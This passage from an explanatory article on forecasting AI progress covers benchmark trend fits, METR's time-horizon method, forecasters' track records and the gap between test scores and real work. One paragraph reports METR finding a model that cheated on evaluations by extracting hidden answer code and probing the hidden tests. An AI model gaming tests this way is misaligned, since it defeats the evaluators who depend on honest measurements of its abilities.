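Forecasts from real data are similarly uncertain, even after years of scores. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the record scores on five benchmarks, and compared them using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complicated formulas. On three of the benchmarks, the three fits came within 2.3 points of one another, so an S-curve could hardly be distinguished from a straight line. The line was clearly best for MATH, and the S-curves were clearly better for GPQA Diamond.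 The estimated ceilings were also unreliable. The estimate for one coding test was 104%, although the maximum possible score is 100%. The estimate for GPQA Diamond was 92%, but the best models now score about 96%.

A smooth curve also fails to predict sudden jumps. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% at launch to either 62.7% or 99.9% six months later, depending on the harness. No curve drawn through the launch scores would have predicted when that jump happened.

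A test that nobody has built yet has no scores to forecast from, and scores on other tests are a poor substitute. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from a chart of older benchmarks. A reader in 2013 might have estimated the speech recognition scores of 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

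### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, uses human working time as a common scale for comparing tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

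Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a human would take. The model is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the wait until models can do a longer task is

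wait = doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ current horizon)

Going from two hours to 16 hours takes three doublings, or 393 days at 131 days per doubling.

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Three doublings could therefore take from nine to 19 months.

For a new test, the task length is often also a guess. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski estimated that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild one of MirrorCode's programs, whose original version has about 16,000 lines. He called the estimate extremely speculative. If the true time were half or twice his estimate, the forecast would move by one doubling time.

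The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so models passed through this easier range during the period that produced the 131-day figure. That trend may therefore overestimate how quickly AI will progress on tasks lasting many hours.

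### A check against Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's first take-home test gave candidates four hours, and in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat nearly all of them. METR's January 2026 estimate of that model's horizon is 101 minutes. Reaching four hours from there takes log₂(240 ÷ 101), or about 1.25, doublings, which is 164 days at 131 days per doubling. Counting from the model's release on 22 May 2025, the formula predicts a four-hour horizon in early November, more than five months after Opus 4 beat the test.

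Different inputs change the date but do not remove the error.

| Horizon used | Doubling time | Four hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 101 minutes | 131 days | early November 2025 |
| 101 minutes | 89 days | September 2025 |
| 101 minutes | 196 days | January 2026 |
| 170 minutes, top of METR's 95% range | 89 days | early July 2025 |
| 86 minutes, METR's earlier estimate | 196 days | March 2026 |

The last row is the least accurate, but it is closest to what a forecaster could have calculated in 2025, because METR had not yet published the faster doubling times.

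This is partly because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon describes the whole collection of tasks, so a model can easily beat a particular task that is longer than its horizon. Hume's test was self-contained, precisely specified and scored by a program, all of which suit models.

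The two events also differ. METR tests whether a model completes a task that takes an expert a certain time, while Opus 4 only had to get further on Hume's test than the candidates did in the time allowed.

For Anthropic's second test, the formula's date was about five months too early. The test lasted two hours, only a quarter of a doubling beyond Opus 4's horizon, so the formula gives late June 2025. But no model matched the best candidate's result until Claude Opus 4.5 that November. For the earlier test, in which a model had to beat nearly all candidates rather than match the best, the formula's date was about five months too late. Forecasters can't tell from task length alone which people a model has to beat.

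### How well forecasters have done

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in 2021 to predict benchmark scores for the following years. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute has continued to collect forecasts, including one for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

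In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a prediction about METR's horizons that she had published in January, before she joined METR.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's contest: recognising images altered to fool models, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
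| 2022 tournament: AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | reached in July 2025 |
| Designers of Humanity's Last Exam: end of 2025 | over 50% plausible | about 38% in early 2026 |
| Cotra: longest 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 12 hours by February 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 results: LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | 33% |

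The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, and all of those forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve. On MATH, models nearly reached 52% in 2022, a score Steinhardt's forecasters had expected for 2025. The superforecasters predicted the olympiad result less accurately than the experts, so general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI. The institute also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

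Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra judged it much too conservative. She had extended the trend of slightly under two doublings a year and added a few hours in case progress had sped up. At that rate, it would have taken around eight months to go from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours to 12 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

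Other forecasts were too fast. Models did not pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam until 2026, later than forecast. *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI development published in 2025, included a fast scenario in which, by late 2026, models could complete software tasks that take people months. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contrasts this with a recent estimate, extrapolated from benchmark scores, that the strongest available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. The *AI 2027* team has since revised its forecasts.

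In December 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 2031, according to a 2025 review by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By late July 2026, the median date had moved to October 2032. This does not necessarily mean the forecasters had become more pessimistic, because the median wait was between six and seven years both times. If an event has the same chance of happening each month until it occurs, its median date moves back by a month for every month it does not happen.

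The direction of past errors is therefore an unreliable guide to correcting the next forecast. Predicting faster progress would have improved the forecasts for MATH and the olympiad but worsened those for altered images and Humanity's Last Exam. Large errors also attract more attention than accurate forecasts, so a list like this one probably makes forecasters look less accurate than they are.

### Too few long tasks

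METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite contains tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report, and warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was above that limit, so the suite could not have reliably shown whether she was right.

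Changing the task suite also changes the estimated trend. When METR added and removed tasks for the January estimates, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Cheating creates an even wider range. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The table shows METR's estimates. It also shows the wait the formula gives before models can complete a 160-hour task (about a month of full-time work), assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

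| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range | Wait until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 500 days |
| discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 150 days |
| as success | over 270 hours | not given | none |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule is reasonable for estimating what the model can do legitimately, but if a model cheats on a task it could have solved, the rule counts it as unable to solve that task.

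On 20 November 2026, METR published an expanded set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks raise the limit of what METR can measure, but timing people on them requires a lot of specialist work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours.

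### Training targets and pauses

A forecast from past scores assumes that developers will not start working much harder on the test. Krakauer points out that they optimise their models against known benchmarks, so publishing a test can raise the scores on it. Training on CAPTCHAs, for example, more than doubled one open model's score. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. A test that a program can mark is therefore also easy to train for.

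Pauses, by contrast, lengthen the lag. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks is about a tenth of a 131-day doubling time, so such a pause would barely change a forecast, but a six-month pause across the industry would change it a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

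Companies can also delay releasing a model while they keep training, which can lengthen the measured lag without changing what their models can do. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models the company had not released.

### From a beaten test to automated work

Even an accurate forecast of when AI will beat a test does not give the date when AI can do the corresponding job. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's full day of work. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, while an experienced employee can rely on months of background knowledge. The tasks mostly involve software, and they have clear goals that a program can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks.

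Figures from inside AI companies show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of around two or three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, was 12 hours.

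*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds an even wider gap at a success rate of 80%. It estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes the essay's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability, because an expert can do a familiar task much faster than the outsiders whose times METR uses. The essay puts the expected effect of this at up to tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

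Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. An average would be a poor guide to when any one of these jobs might need fewer people.

Models do particularly badly when the work requires judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

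In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that an agent can handle the programming in a research project, the part that benchmarks measure best, and still not produce research that specialists accept.
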